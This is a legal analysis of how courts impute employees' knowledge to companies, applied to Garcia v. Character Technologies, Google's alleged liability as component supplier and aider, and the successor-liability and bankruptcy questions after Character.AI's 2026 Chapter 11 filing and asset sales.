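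The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected collective knowledge as a way to prove that a company acted knowingly under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly submit false claims for government money. SAIC, a contractor, had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials while working for companies with an interest in the subject. The trial judge had told jurors that SAIC was liable for what all its employees collectively knew. Crowell's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010) quotes the appeals court's objection to "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge". The court still found enough evidence for a jury to decide, under the proper standard, that SAIC had knowingly made false claims.

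Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) reports that some courts have followed the bank case, but that acceptance is far from universal, particularly in civil lawsuits. Families suing a chatbot company would therefore be unwise to rely on adding together what the tester, the analyst and the support worker knew, and would do better to find one manager who received all three reports. If they couldn't find one, they could argue that a careful company would have brought the reports together. That is a negligence claim, which does not require proof that anyone knew the whole story.

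### What two companies know as a tester moves between them

In an invented example, a tester works for lab A, leaves for startup B, and returns to A through a license-and-hire deal. Both companies are developing companion chatbots, and the tester tests them in each job.

| Date | Event | What A knows | What B knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3, 2025 | The tester writes a confidential report for A: its chatbot pleads in 40 of 200 conversations | A's result | Nothing from the tester |
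| July 1, 2025 | The tester leaves A and joins B | A's result, from its files and remaining staff | The general danger, but not A's result |
| November 10, 2025 | The tester finds that B's chatbot pleads in 60 of 200 conversations | A's result only | B's result |
| February 2, 2026 | A licenses B's technology and test results and hires the tester | Both results | B's result, from its files and remaining staff |

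On **March 3**, the law treats A as knowing the test result, because finding such failures is the tester's job. Marking the report "confidential" doesn't change this, since the tester owes the duty of confidentiality to A. A would be treated as knowing the result even if the head of product never opened the report.

On July 1, A keeps the report and the knowledge of anyone still there who read it. If A had lost the report and nobody else had read it, it would be less certain whether A still knew what it said. *New England Trust* would support a claim that A still knew as long as it continued with the same chatbot. B does not learn the figure of 40 in 200, because the tester owes A a duty not to disclose it. But B gets the benefit and the burden of the tester's general skill and knowledge of public research, which the tester is free to share.

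If the tester broke the agreement and told B's chief executive about the report, B would probably know about it from that moment. The chief executive has no duty to A to keep the fact from B, and would have it in mind when deciding whether to launch.

On **November 10**, B knows its result because its employee found it at work. A does not know B's result, because the tester no longer works for A. If B's chatbot harms a user in December, nobody can use the tester's later return to A to show that A knew the result at the time.

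On **February 2**, the law treats A as knowing B's result, because the license lets the tester disclose it and it matters to the tester's new job. A could also argue that it didn't know the result if the deal had included no license or if A had assigned the tester to a search engine. But if B's test reports had ended up in A's files anyway, a court might count those as A's knowledge, as Gerber allowed for New GM. B still has its own copy, so it still knows the result while it keeps running the chatbot, even though the tester has left.

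Knowing about B's result does not by itself make A liable for B's chatbot. A also has to do something wrong, such as releasing a similar chatbot without fixing the problem or knowingly helping B keep a dangerous one running.

### When it matters what the company knew

In a negligence case, a company can be liable for a danger it should have discovered. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a leading asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to "the knowledge and skill of an expert", which meant they had to keep up with scientific research and test their products. If a court applies this standard to a chatbot, published warnings such as those in the LaMDA paper can count against its maker even if no employee has read them.

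Imputation therefore matters less in these cases. B should have tested its chatbot for pleading replies whether or not it hired a tester from A. Proof that B actually knew about the replies would still help an injured user, because jurors are likely to judge a company more harshly for ignoring a test result than for failing to run the test.

For aiding and abetting, by contrast, the person suing generally has to prove that the defendant actually knew of someone else's wrongful conduct and gave substantial help. Proof that a cloud provider should have realized its customer's chatbot was dangerous would not be enough. Megan Garcia's claim that Google aided Character.AI therefore depended partly on what Google actually knew.

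In principle, knowledge imputed to a company can count as actual knowledge. DeMott writes that a principal can be in the same position "as if she had actual personal knowledge" of what her agent knew. Courts do not always use the same words. In Carroll, the court called the brokers' knowledge "constructive", a term lawyers often use for facts someone should have found out, but it saw no difference between constructive and actual knowledge in that case. A plaintiff's safest course is to name an employee, show exactly what they knew, and explain how it related to their job.

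The employee must also have known the relevant fact. Someone who worked on LaMDA and remembered that people can become dependent on chatbots would know about a general risk, but not necessarily that a particular startup was harming its users or that its conduct was wrongful.

Punitive damages can require proof of what more senior people knew or did. In California, a company generally has to pay them for an employee's misconduct only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved, approved it, or knowingly employed someone unfit. What a tester privately knew would rarely be enough, but it might be enough if a senior executive received a memo about the problem and then launched the product.

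### Does the confidentiality exception reward silence?

In July 2025, startup B is legally safer if its new tester says nothing about A's report, because B can then say that it did not know. If the tester tells the chief executive, a plaintiff can later ask why B launched anyway. DeMott defends imputation because it stops companies from gaining an advantage by avoiding bad news. The exception restores some of that advantage, as the ruling in *X.AI v. OpenAI* may also do, and it applies to recruits who may know the most about dangers at other labs.

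But the tester stays quiet because of trade secret law and the agreement with A, not because of the exception. If courts abolished the exception, the tester would still be unable to share the report, and B would become responsible for a fact it could not lawfully learn. B's easiest response would be to stop hiring experienced testers from competitors. Its users would then lose the benefit of the tester's general skill as well as the figures.

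The tester's silence also gives B only limited protection. The exception does not cover published research or anything the tester discovers at B, and it is no defense to a claim that B should have tested its chatbot. It helps B most when a plaintiff has to prove actual knowledge or wants punitive damages. In those cases the criticism is fair, since B could escape liability just because its tester obeyed a duty to a competitor.

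The better remedy is for Lab A to narrow the duty of silence, so that former employees could disclose findings about serious harm to users but would still have to keep its training methods secret. The exception would then no longer cover those findings, because the tester would be free to share them. B's lawyers might not welcome this, because B would actually know about the danger and the law would treat B as knowing, but B would also be able to fix it.

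The law could also change how courts decide what a company knows. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019), which is about corporate crime, proposes that courts look at how well a company manages information and what similar companies would have realized from the same facts. It argues that ordinary imputation discourages companies from letting employees learn too much, because each additional fact an employee knows can help a prosecutor. Under the proposed test, B would gain less by keeping the tester away from troubling user complaints, because a court could ask what other chatbot companies would have concluded from them.

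## What the court decided in Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court in Orlando, Florida. She argued that Character.AI was a dangerous product and that her son Sewell's dependence on it led to his suicide. It was the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a summary by Tech Justice Law, one of the two organizations representing Sewell's parents.

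The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. She ruled on May 21, 2025, in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), and rejected only one of Garcia's claims against them, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. On these motions to dismiss, she asked only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, made each claim plausible, and she made no finding about what Google did or knew. (The order gives the date of Sewell's death as February 28, 2025, which is a misprint for 2024.)

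### Speech and products

Two of the defenses did not depend on what anyone knew. The defendants argued that Character.AI's replies are speech, which its users have a constitutional right to receive. If so, the First Amendment might have barred the whole case. Conway let the company assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the replies are speech. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media but had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything.

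Conway did not go as far as concluding that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires, though Tech Justice Law describes her decision that way. The free speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory on its page about the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman says strings of words are obviously speech and thinks the only real question is who is speaking.

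The defendants also argued that Character.AI is a service, while strict product liability covers only products. Conway ruled that Garcia could sue over the app's design, including the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not over the ideas in the conversations. Goldman thinks this distinction is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. For example, if a red team found that a chatbot pleaded with users in 40 of 200 conversations, each plea would be content, but the habit of pleading would look like a design defect. Conway's treatment of human mannerisms suggests that she would have called the habit design.

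### Google as the maker of a component

As Conway explained Florida law, a company that supplies a part can be liable for harm caused by the finished product if the part itself is defective and causes the harm. The company can also be liable if it plays a substantial role in integrating the part into the product's design and the integration creates a defect that causes the harm. Strict liability does not require the supplier to know about the defect, so this claim didn't depend on any warning inside Google.

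Google replied that Garcia had not identified any proprietary Google component in Character.AI. Conway agreed that Google had not supplied a component if Garcia meant only that Character.AI resembled LaMDA, whose technology Google had made public. Conway cited *Levine v. Wyeth*, in which a court refused to treat drug companies as component suppliers just because a generic manufacturer had copied their label. By the same reasoning, a lab that publishes a method does not become a component supplier to everyone who uses it.

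But Garcia had also alleged that engineers first built the underlying model at Google and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI's design. She pointed to a partnership that began in May 2023, under which Google Cloud supplied the specialized chips that ran the model. Without them, she alleged, Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". Conway decided that this alleged involvement was enough for the claim to go ahead.

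She contrasted it with a case about car seats, in which a court held that the manufacturer had not substantially participated in building the seats into Saturn's cars, even though it had designed them with Saturn. But the comparison may help Google, since a seat designed for one model of car seems more closely tied to the finished product than computing power does.

The claim would therefore have depended heavily on the alleged intellectual property. If a jury had believed Shazeer's sworn denial that the model used anything proprietary from Google, Garcia would have had mostly the chips and the public research to rely on, and Conway had already said the research didn't count.

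Goldman worries that the ruling could make any developer strictly liable if it lets other companies build on its model, and that developers would respond by offering only their own products. Conway was considering an unusually close relationship, but she didn't say how much involvement could make a developer liable, so the concern is reasonable.

Google said it strongly disagreed with the decision. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a spokesperson denied that Google had created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". Matt Bergman, a lawyer for Garcia, called it historic that Google could be liable as a component maker for supplying the infrastructure behind the chatbot, though the decision only gave Garcia the chance to prove that claim.

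### Cloud computing and Twitter v. Taamneh

Garcia also claimed that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. This claim required her to show that Character Technologies committed a wrong, that Google knew about it, and that Google gave it substantial assistance.

Google's alleged assistance was largely the same computing power. Its best precedent was *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their platforms. The Supreme Court ruled for the companies, reasoning that the Islamic State had used the platforms "just like everyone else" and that the companies' algorithms had recommended its posts the same way as any other content.

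Conway thought Google's cloud services were different because they were available only to highly sophisticated customers and Google had tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. She also considered Garcia's allegations about how much and how long Google helped, and how close the two companies were.

Two technology trade associations, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), filed a brief arguing that this conflicts with *Taamneh*, which requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. They thought the tailoring meant only that Character.AI had chosen and configured tools from Google's public range, as any business customer does. They quoted Google's argument that Garcia had described only "a general service, available to numerous other business customers". They warned that if providing such a service is enough for liability, someone could sue the payment company Stripe or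 the network company Cloudflare over what their customers do.

The point about tailoring is probably right, since large cloud customers are usually sophisticated and nearly all of them configure what they buy. But the comparison with Stripe leaves out that Google had employed the startup's founders, had refused to release their earlier chatbot, and held a note that could turn into shares in their company. Those facts are better evidence of what Google might have known than of how much its chips helped.

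### What Google had to know

Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge, which Google would not have had even if it had been reckless in failing to find out. In *Lamm v. State Street*, a federal appeals court held that a bank does not have actual knowledge of wrongdoing just because it ignored "red flags" on a customer's account.

Google argued that aiding and abetting could not apply to a defective product, because a manufacturer can be strictly liable without knowing about the defect. Judge Conway rejected this argument in a footnote, reasoning that a plaintiff can still try to prove that the company helping the manufacturer knew about the defect.

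Plaintiffs can prove actual knowledge with indirect evidence. Conway's main example was *Perlman v. Wells Fargo*, a case about a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The complaint alleged that one of the bank's fraud investigators had looked into the fraudster's accounts and quickly concluded that their activity was unusual. It also alleged that an internal report contained numerous entries about the accounts. The appeals court held that these allegations made it plausible that the bank knew about the scheme.

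Garcia alleged that internal Google reports had revealed defects in LaMDA, the model on which she says Character Technologies built its chatbot, and that several Google employees had studied the dangers Google's models posed to users. Conway concluded that these allegations amounted to more than a claim that Google had ignored red flags. If true, they could support an inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies "was distributing a defective product to the public".

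That inference is weaker than the one in *Perlman*, where the bank's investigator had examined the fraudster's own accounts. Google's researchers had examined Google's models, and the warnings Garcia relied on dated from before Character.AI opened to the public. The only warning Conway quotes is from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which was publicly available.

### From LaMDA in 2021 to Character.AI in 2023

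Evidence that Google knew LaMDA was dangerous in 2021 would not have been enough to show that it knew Character.AI was dangerous in 2023. A jury would also have needed evidence that the new chatbot had the same defect, that someone at Google knew this, and that they knew Character Technologies hadn't fixed it.

Suppose lab A has a report showing that its companion chatbot pleads with users in 40 of 200 conversations. Two years later, A sells computing power to startup B, which is launching its own companion chatbot. The report gives A good reason to suspect that B's chatbot also pleads with users, and a careful supplier might ask to see B's tests. But B may have trained its chatbot differently, or reduced the failures from 40 to 2. Until someone at A finds out whether B's chatbot pleads, A only suspects that it does and lacks actual knowledge.

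Goldman makes a similar objection. At this stage, Conway could not consider evidence of what Google did about the problem after 2021 or what Character.AI changed after its founders left Google. If Google believed that either company had dealt with the concern, it lacked the actual knowledge that the claim requires. Goldman thinks such evidence could change the result at summary judgment, when a judge reviews the evidence before trial.

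In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats, according to Fortune. The announcement came 20 months after Sewell's death, too late to show that Google thought the app was safe in 2023.

It also matters how each defect could have been fixed. A better filter could remove sexual messages, and Google might reasonably have assumed that Character.AI had one. It is much harder to see what would have fixed the central defect in Garcia's case, that the characters seemed human. Character.AI was selling that quality, and anyone at Google could have seen it by opening the app. Garcia would still have needed to show that someone at Google did so and understood that the app was harming people.

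The best evidence would have been about Character.AI itself. Garcia alleged that Google had access to the app's user data, including Sewell's. Conway let a claim for unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit unfairly) go ahead partly for that reason, although she noted that discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, might show the allegation was false. Even if Google had access to millions of conversations, that would not prove that anyone there read them.

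Google's reported threat to remove Character.AI from the Play store at least concerned the product at issue, but the evidence for the threat is weak, and Google may have made it after Sewell's death. Garcia's allegations were probably enough to survive a motion to dismiss, but a verdict against Google would have required stronger evidence that someone there knew what was happening on Character.AI.

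### Whose knowledge counted

Conway based the inference about Google's knowledge on reports and researchers at Google. She did not rely on what Shazeer and De Freitas knew. They left Google in November 2021 and came back in August 2024. Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023 and died in February 2024, so their return could not have helped Garcia's case, because neither founder worked for Google while he was using the app.

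The founders took their new jobs at Google in 2024, after Sewell had died. Anything they learned at Character.AI about dependent users and brought to those jobs therefore cannot show that Google knowingly aided a wrong in 2023.

The general rule of imputation would probably treat what the founders learned about LaMDA's dangers during their first period at Google as Google's knowledge, because building LaMDA was their job. But this would have added little to the reports Google allegedly already had. Garcia also claimed that the founders had begun working on their startup before they left. Even if they had, Google would have had a strong argument that the project was their own business, and knowing about a plan for a chatbot is not the same as knowing about defects in an app that launched a year later.

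The order therefore does not settle whether a company learns about a startup's injured users when it hires the founders and licenses the technology. A lawsuit by someone harmed on Character.AI in 2025 would be a better test, because both founders worked for Google then and a license probably let them share what they knew. The plaintiff would have to show that the founders' knowledge was relevant to their work on Google's own models, and that Google was still giving Character.AI substantial help.

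Conway was less precise about whose knowledge mattered in the negligence claim, which requires a foreseeable risk rather than actual knowledge. She wrote that the defendants as a group knew the risks and created a danger by releasing Character.AI, although Google had not released it. Google had objected that five of the eight claims against it did not distinguish between the defendants. Conway conceded that the complaint was "not a model of clarity" but thought it gave each defendant enough notice of the claims against it.

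The judge also let Garcia's failure-to-warn claim proceed. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son, Sewell, off the app if she had known how dangerous it was. If she is right, the warnings Google's researchers had written about humanlike chatbots could have been useful to her, but she did not know about the danger until after Sewell died.

### The founders and their company

The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Shazeer swore that he had never lived or done business in Florida, and Garcia conceded that the ordinary rules did not give the court jurisdiction over either founder. She argued instead that Character Technologies was their alter ego, meaning that they and the company were in effect the same.

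To succeed, she had to show that the founders controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury. To show an improper purpose, she relied on Google's earlier refusals to release LaMDA, which she also used as evidence of what Google knew. She alleged that the founders had left Google and started the company to bypass Google's safety protocols and protect Google's brand, then returned to Google in a deal that left behind "a shell of a company".

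Garcia's complaint never used the phrase "alter ego". The founders said they had not realized this was her theory, and their sworn statements did not address it. Conway therefore denied their motions without prejudice, which meant they could try again after Garcia had 90 days to gather evidence about jurisdiction.

In a footnote, Conway explained that any power she had over the founders would come from imputing the company's acts to them. Courts usually impute individuals' acts to their company instead.

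Shazeer filed a new motion in August 2025, after giving Garcia's lawyers about 430 documents. Garcia attached the motion to her Senate testimony. In it, Shazeer argued that the alter ego theory applies only when the company is based in Florida, while Character Technologies is a Delaware corporation with its main office in California. He also said it was a real company, with a board, outside accountants and nearly $200 million from investors. Miller (2025) reported in *Character.AI cofounders fight 'alter-ego' theory in US lawsuit over teen's suicide* that both founders made similar points.

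Shazeer denied that he had left Google because of its safety policies, but he also argued that it would not matter if he had. His lawyers said that starting a company to make an allegedly unsafe product, or to bypass another company's safety rules, is not the kind of improper conduct that lets a court disregard a corporation's separate legal status.

This argument is probably strong legally, because the alter ego doctrine is aimed at people who use a company to defraud creditors or evade a law, and Google's safety policies were not law. If courts accept the argument, a researcher can leave a lab to escape its safety rules and keep the protection that a new company gives its founders. But founders can still be personally liable for their own wrongful acts, and a court in their home state could hear the case without the alter ego theory.

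Sewell's parents replied that the founders knew the danger of AI chatbots, dominated the company's management and personally took part in the misconduct, according to Mealey's *Character Technologies Defendants Belong In Florida Court, Family Says* (2025). The two sides were still arguing about this in December 2025. Law360's timeline of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, lists no decision on the new motion before the companies agreed to settle.

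### The settlement and what it left undecided

In July 2025, Conway refused to let Google and Character Technologies appeal her order immediately. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if they won the appeal, and that the appeals court would have to analyze Garcia's factual allegations.

On January 7, 2026, the two companies agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or show good cause to reopen it. The companies also agreed to settle four related lawsuits by other families. The five cases came from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, and the companies did not announce what they would pay. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy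 that October, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described Garcia's suit as settled.

As a result, no judge or jury decided whether Character.AI's model contained anything proprietary from Google, whether anyone at Google knew that the app was harming users, or whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death. Other courts can cite Conway's order, but a trial court's decision does not bind them, and the settlement ended the chance of an appeal that might have produced a binding decision.

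No court appears to have ruled on Google's liability for Character.AI since then. Kentucky's suit, filed in January 2026, does not name Google. The state seeks $2,000 for each willful violation, so what the founders knew could matter. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) found no ruling in the materials it reviewed.

Much of the evidence in Garcia's case is also still secret. Garcia told the Senate in September 2025 that her lawyers had read what Sewell wrote in the minutes before he died, but that she had not been allowed to. Character Technologies had claimed the messages as confidential trade secrets. Conversations like his could help safety researchers at other companies recognize the same pattern in their own chatbots, but a settlement does not require anyone to share them.

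## Who is liable after the founders leave and the startup fails

The January 2026 settlements covered five families' lawsuits. Anyone else who says a Character.AI chatbot harmed them still has to find someone who is legally responsible and can pay. The startup filed for bankruptcy nine months after the settlements. Google had never bought it, and both founders had left in 2024.

### When a buyer takes on the seller's liabilities

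A company that buys another company's assets does not normally take on the seller's liabilities. The seller remains liable and can use the purchase price to pay. Successor liability is a set of exceptions to this rule. American courts usually list four: the buyer agreed to take on the liabilities, the deal was in effect a merger, the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or the parties used the sale to cheat the seller's creditors.

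In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), the California Supreme Court added a fifth exception. Ray fell from a ladder whose maker had sold its business and dissolved. The buyer kept the factory, workers, designs and brand name, and went on making the same ladders. None of the four existing exceptions applied, but the court held the buyer strictly liable, partly because the sale had left Ray with nobody else to sue and the buyer was profiting from the old company's reputation. Only a minority of states accept this "product line" exception. Florida, where Megan Garcia sued, rejected it in 1982.

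### Google's deal under each exception

Nothing public suggests that Google agreed, in its contract with Character.AI, to pay people whom Character.AI had injured. The contract is secret, so a plaintiff would have to get it through discovery to be sure.

Courts decide whether a deal was a **merger in fact** by considering whether the seller's shareholders became shareholders of the buyer, whether the seller soon dissolved, whether the buyer took on the debts needed to keep the business going, and whether the same managers and staff carried on the same work. A plaintiff could point out that both founders and 30 researchers moved to Google together. But Character.AI's investors reportedly received cash, and the startup ran its own app for another two years. Some courts won't find a merger in fact unless the seller's shareholders become shareholders of the buyer, as a federal appeals court held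 in 2003 under New York law.

The **mere continuation** exception gives a plaintiff in California a slightly better chance. According to *Ray*, earlier California cases had applied it only if the same people were officers, directors or shareholders of both companies, or if the buyer had not paid an adequate price that was available to the seller's unsecured creditors. Google's reported $2.7 billion was more than adequate, but most of it seems to have gone to shareholders, from whom an injured user could not easily recover it. However, Google was a huge company with its own chatbots long before the deal, so it is hard to describe it as the continuation of a startup with 130 employees, especially one that was still operating.

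Legal scholarship on these deals mostly concerns competition, but some of it bears on this point. Mark Lemley and Matthew Wansley argue in *Coopting Disruption* (2025) that the largest technology companies buy off startups that threaten them and redirect the startups' people and assets to their own needs. Although they mean this as criticism, it would help Google here, because a buyer that assigns the team to different work is not continuing the seller's business, and Google assigned Shazeer to Gemini.

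A large company could hire a startup's engineers without paying its investors. John Coyle and Gregg Polsky concluded in *Acqui-Hiring* (2013) that it pays them because engineers who abandon their investors risk their reputation in Silicon Valley, where they may need funding again. An injured teenager's parents have no such leverage, which may be part of why investors get paid in these deals while other claimants are left to seek compensation from the startup.

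To prove **fraud**, a plaintiff would need evidence that the parties arranged the deal to escape the startup's debts, and no such evidence is public. Under a related claim that does not require bad intent, a bankrupt company can sometimes recover money it paid out without getting fair value in return, if it was insolvent at the time or the payment left it with too little capital.

The federal rule covers payments made within two years before the bankruptcy filing, while California and Delaware generally allow four. Google's deal was 26 months old when Character.AI filed, so payments made in August 2024 would be too old for the federal rule but recent enough for the state ones. Because the startup survived for two years after the deal, it would be difficult to prove that it was insolvent in 2024.

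Such claims do get brought. In *Drivetrain, LLC v. Rogas*, a Delaware bankruptcy case, a trust set up in a failed startup's bankruptcy sued the startup's former principal. The trust also held claims against early investors who had sold shares back to the company. However, that startup's business was largely a fraud, and nobody has shown anything comparable at Character.AI.

The plaintiff's biggest problem is that all of these exceptions are meant for cases where the buyer took over the seller's assets or business, while Google took a non-exclusive license and left Character.AI with its technology, its app and its users.

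### Why Character.AI filed for bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganization or sale. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would shut down the platform if no buyer offered to keep it running.

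The company's figures suggest it would have been in serious trouble even without the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats numbers that 404 Media took from a declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. From January through August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Adams also wrote that many employees had quit because they "began questioning Character's long-term viability".

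The company owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It told the court that it had more than 200 creditors and other parties to notify, but by mid-October it had not filed its schedules of assets and debts.

### A second license-and-hire deal

Disney opened the bidding in the startup's auction with a $20 million offer for a license. Lang (2026) reported in *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI* that Disney had already hired the former chief executive and was recruiting most of the workforce, with a budget of $180 million. Rijo (2026) reported in *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney* that 66 of the last 86 employees went to Disney. Disney had set aside nine times as much for the people as for the license, and a startup's creditors get nothing from its former employees'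 new salaries.

The two companies had signed the main agreements on September 18, more than three weeks before the bankruptcy. Disney prepaid $5.5 million, which the startup could keep no matter who won the auction, and would receive a $700,000 fee if someone outbid it. A coalition of states calculated that a rival bid of about $15.2 million would leave the startup as well off as Disney's $20 million, because 15.2 + 5.5 − 0.7 = 20. The proposed rules nevertheless set the minimum rival bid at $21.7 million.

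The states also objected to releases that the startup had granted Disney and the former chief executive before filing. Rijo reported in *Character.ai rewrites Disney sale notice after 39 states and DC object* (2026) that, under Disney's proposed sale order, the startup would give up its claims against Disney and the staff Disney had hired, going back to "the beginning of time". The order would also bar successor liability claims and, according to the states, block some claims by private litigants and government authorities.

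Eight states that joined the objection later called the bid "nothing more than a veiled attempt to buy releases" (quoted in Rijo's *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say*, 2026). Disney was also getting the technology and most of the staff, so the phrase is too strong if it means Disney wanted nothing else. But a company that recruits a failing startup's team has an obvious reason to want protection from whoever later controls the startup's claims. Judge Brendan Shannon overruled the objections to the bidding rules, but that ruling did not settle whether he would approve the sale.

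### The auction and the people still owed money

The startup auctioned the app separately. On December 2, it announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the platform, brand and AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million. Disney won the license and "certain Company claims" for $20 million. Google was not a winner or the backup bidder. Shannon is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8, and the company hopes to close them around December 31.

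Smirks and Pangs, a startup less than a month old, tried to keep its backer secret until the judge insisted on disclosure, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The backer is Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. If the app hurts someone after the sale, the victim can sue Smirks and Pangs, but Octave will usually have the same protection as any other investor.

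The winning bid for the app includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). With Disney's $20 million, the total is $44.7 million, less than the startup's reported debts. The startup had also been losing $8 million to $9 million a month before it filed for bankruptcy, and legal fees and other bankruptcy costs are paid before ordinary creditors.

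People with injury claims are usually ordinary unsecured creditors. The bankruptcy automatically pauses their lawsuits against the startup, and they file claims for a share of whatever money is left. If $10 million remained for $50 million of such claims, someone with a valid $1 million claim would receive $200,000. Liability insurance might pay some of the rest, but the startup's coverage is not public.

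### What a free-and-clear sale removes

A free-and-clear sale, like General Motors' in 2009, protects the buyer from most old lawsuits against the seller, so buyers pay more and creditors share the higher price. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which the court approved, says the startup wants this protection "to the fullest extent authorized". The protection is broad in Delaware, whose federal appeals court held in 2003 that American Airlines had bought TWA's assets free of discrimination claims by TWA employees.

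Three hypothetical users show how this could work. Ana was harmed in 2025, before the sale, so she can seek payment from the bankrupt startup but probably not from the app's new owner. Ben opens an account in 2027, after the sale, and is harmed by a chatbot that the new owner knows is dangerous. He can sue the new owner for its own conduct, because the sale does not excuse what it does afterward. Chloe became dependent on a chatbot in 2025 and is harmed in 2027. Courts could reasonably disagree about her case, because the new owner would argue that her claim began before the sale, and she would argue that the new owner kept the chatbot running.

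People also need a fair chance to object before they lose a claim. The states asked for a plain-language notice, sent to people with injury claims and posted on the platform. The startup put its formal notice on its blog, where former users or their parents could easily miss it.

Selling the startup's assets does not automatically protect Google or the founders. In its 2024 Purdue Pharma decision, the Supreme Court ruled that a reorganization plan cannot release a creditor's claims against someone who is not bankrupt unless the creditor consents, as the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware explains in *In re Smallhold, Inc*. Purdue concerned a plan, not a sale, so the protections Disney wants are still open to argument. But the ruling makes it much harder to use Character.AI's bankruptcy to end an injured user's claims against Shazeer, De Freitas or Google.

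### What the buyers will still know

In the General Motors case, Gerber ruled that a buyer protected from the seller's liabilities by a sale order can still be held to know what its new staff know and what its new files contain. The Character.AI sale would divide that knowledge between two companies. Disney has most of the remaining employees, while Smirks and Pangs would get the app and its records. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) describes an objection by the attorneys general, who say those records include risk scores for users the startup had flagged.

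A careful owner could use the records to learn which characters tend to harm people. The records would also make it hard for the new owner to claim that it had no way of knowing, although a court might want proof that it actually had a particular document. The owner may struggle to interpret the scores, because all but about 20 of the startup's last employees went to Disney. If Disney builds characters for children, its new staff will know a lot about what went wrong at Character.AI, but they will not have the chats.

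Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the transfer of those chats. They said more than 2.1 million accounts belonged to minors, who had told the chatbots intimate things. The startup now says no under-18 accounts or data will go to the buyer. This is probably right for the children's privacy, but the new owner won't see the best evidence of how the app affected those children. A better arrangement would give the buyer findings drawn from the chats, but not the chats themselves, and keep the originals somewhere secure for lawsuits.

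The states set nine conditions in October for anyone acquiring the platform and its data. The standard contract that the startup offered bidders in November included none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). The judge can still add conditions when he rules on the sale.

### When founders and researchers are personally liable

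Under section 7.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, people are liable for their own wrongful acts even when they commit them for an employer. A job title alone does not make someone liable, and under section 7.02, breaking a duty to one's employer does not by itself give an injured outsider a claim. The injured person has to show that the employee owed them a duty and broke it.

The 1986 case *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* is a good guide to what this means for managers. Frances T. lived in a condominium complex with a crime problem and installed extra lights outside her home. The board ordered her to remove them, and someone attacked her on the first night without the lights. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally, holding that directors can be liable if they authorize or take part in harmful conduct, or if they know of a danger under their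 control and carelessly fail to act.

A founder who reads in a report that a companion chatbot pleads with lonely users, and orders the launch anyway, is much like those directors. The tester who wrote the report is in a different position, having had no power to stop the launch and having done what a careful person in that job should do. Even a tester who missed the problem would usually have a good defense, since the company decided how much testing to pay for and whether the results were good enough.

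Plaintiffs also have little to gain from suing an ordinary researcher, who has less money than the company. California employers generally must cover losses that employees suffer doing their jobs, so the company would often pay anyway. If the company goes bankrupt, the researcher's right to reimbursement may be worth very little. A researcher would run a much greater risk of liability by falsifying a test result or hiding one from the people deciding on a launch, because that would be the researcher's own wrongdoing.

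Resigning doesn't change a founder's liability for past conduct. If a founder approved a dangerous feature in 2023 and it hurt someone in January 2024, leaving that August is no defense. The departure matters more for later injuries. By 2026, Character.AI had new managers and had moved to models built by others, and it had had two years to fix its old mistakes. A founder could argue that the company's later decisions, rather than the original design, caused an injury that year.

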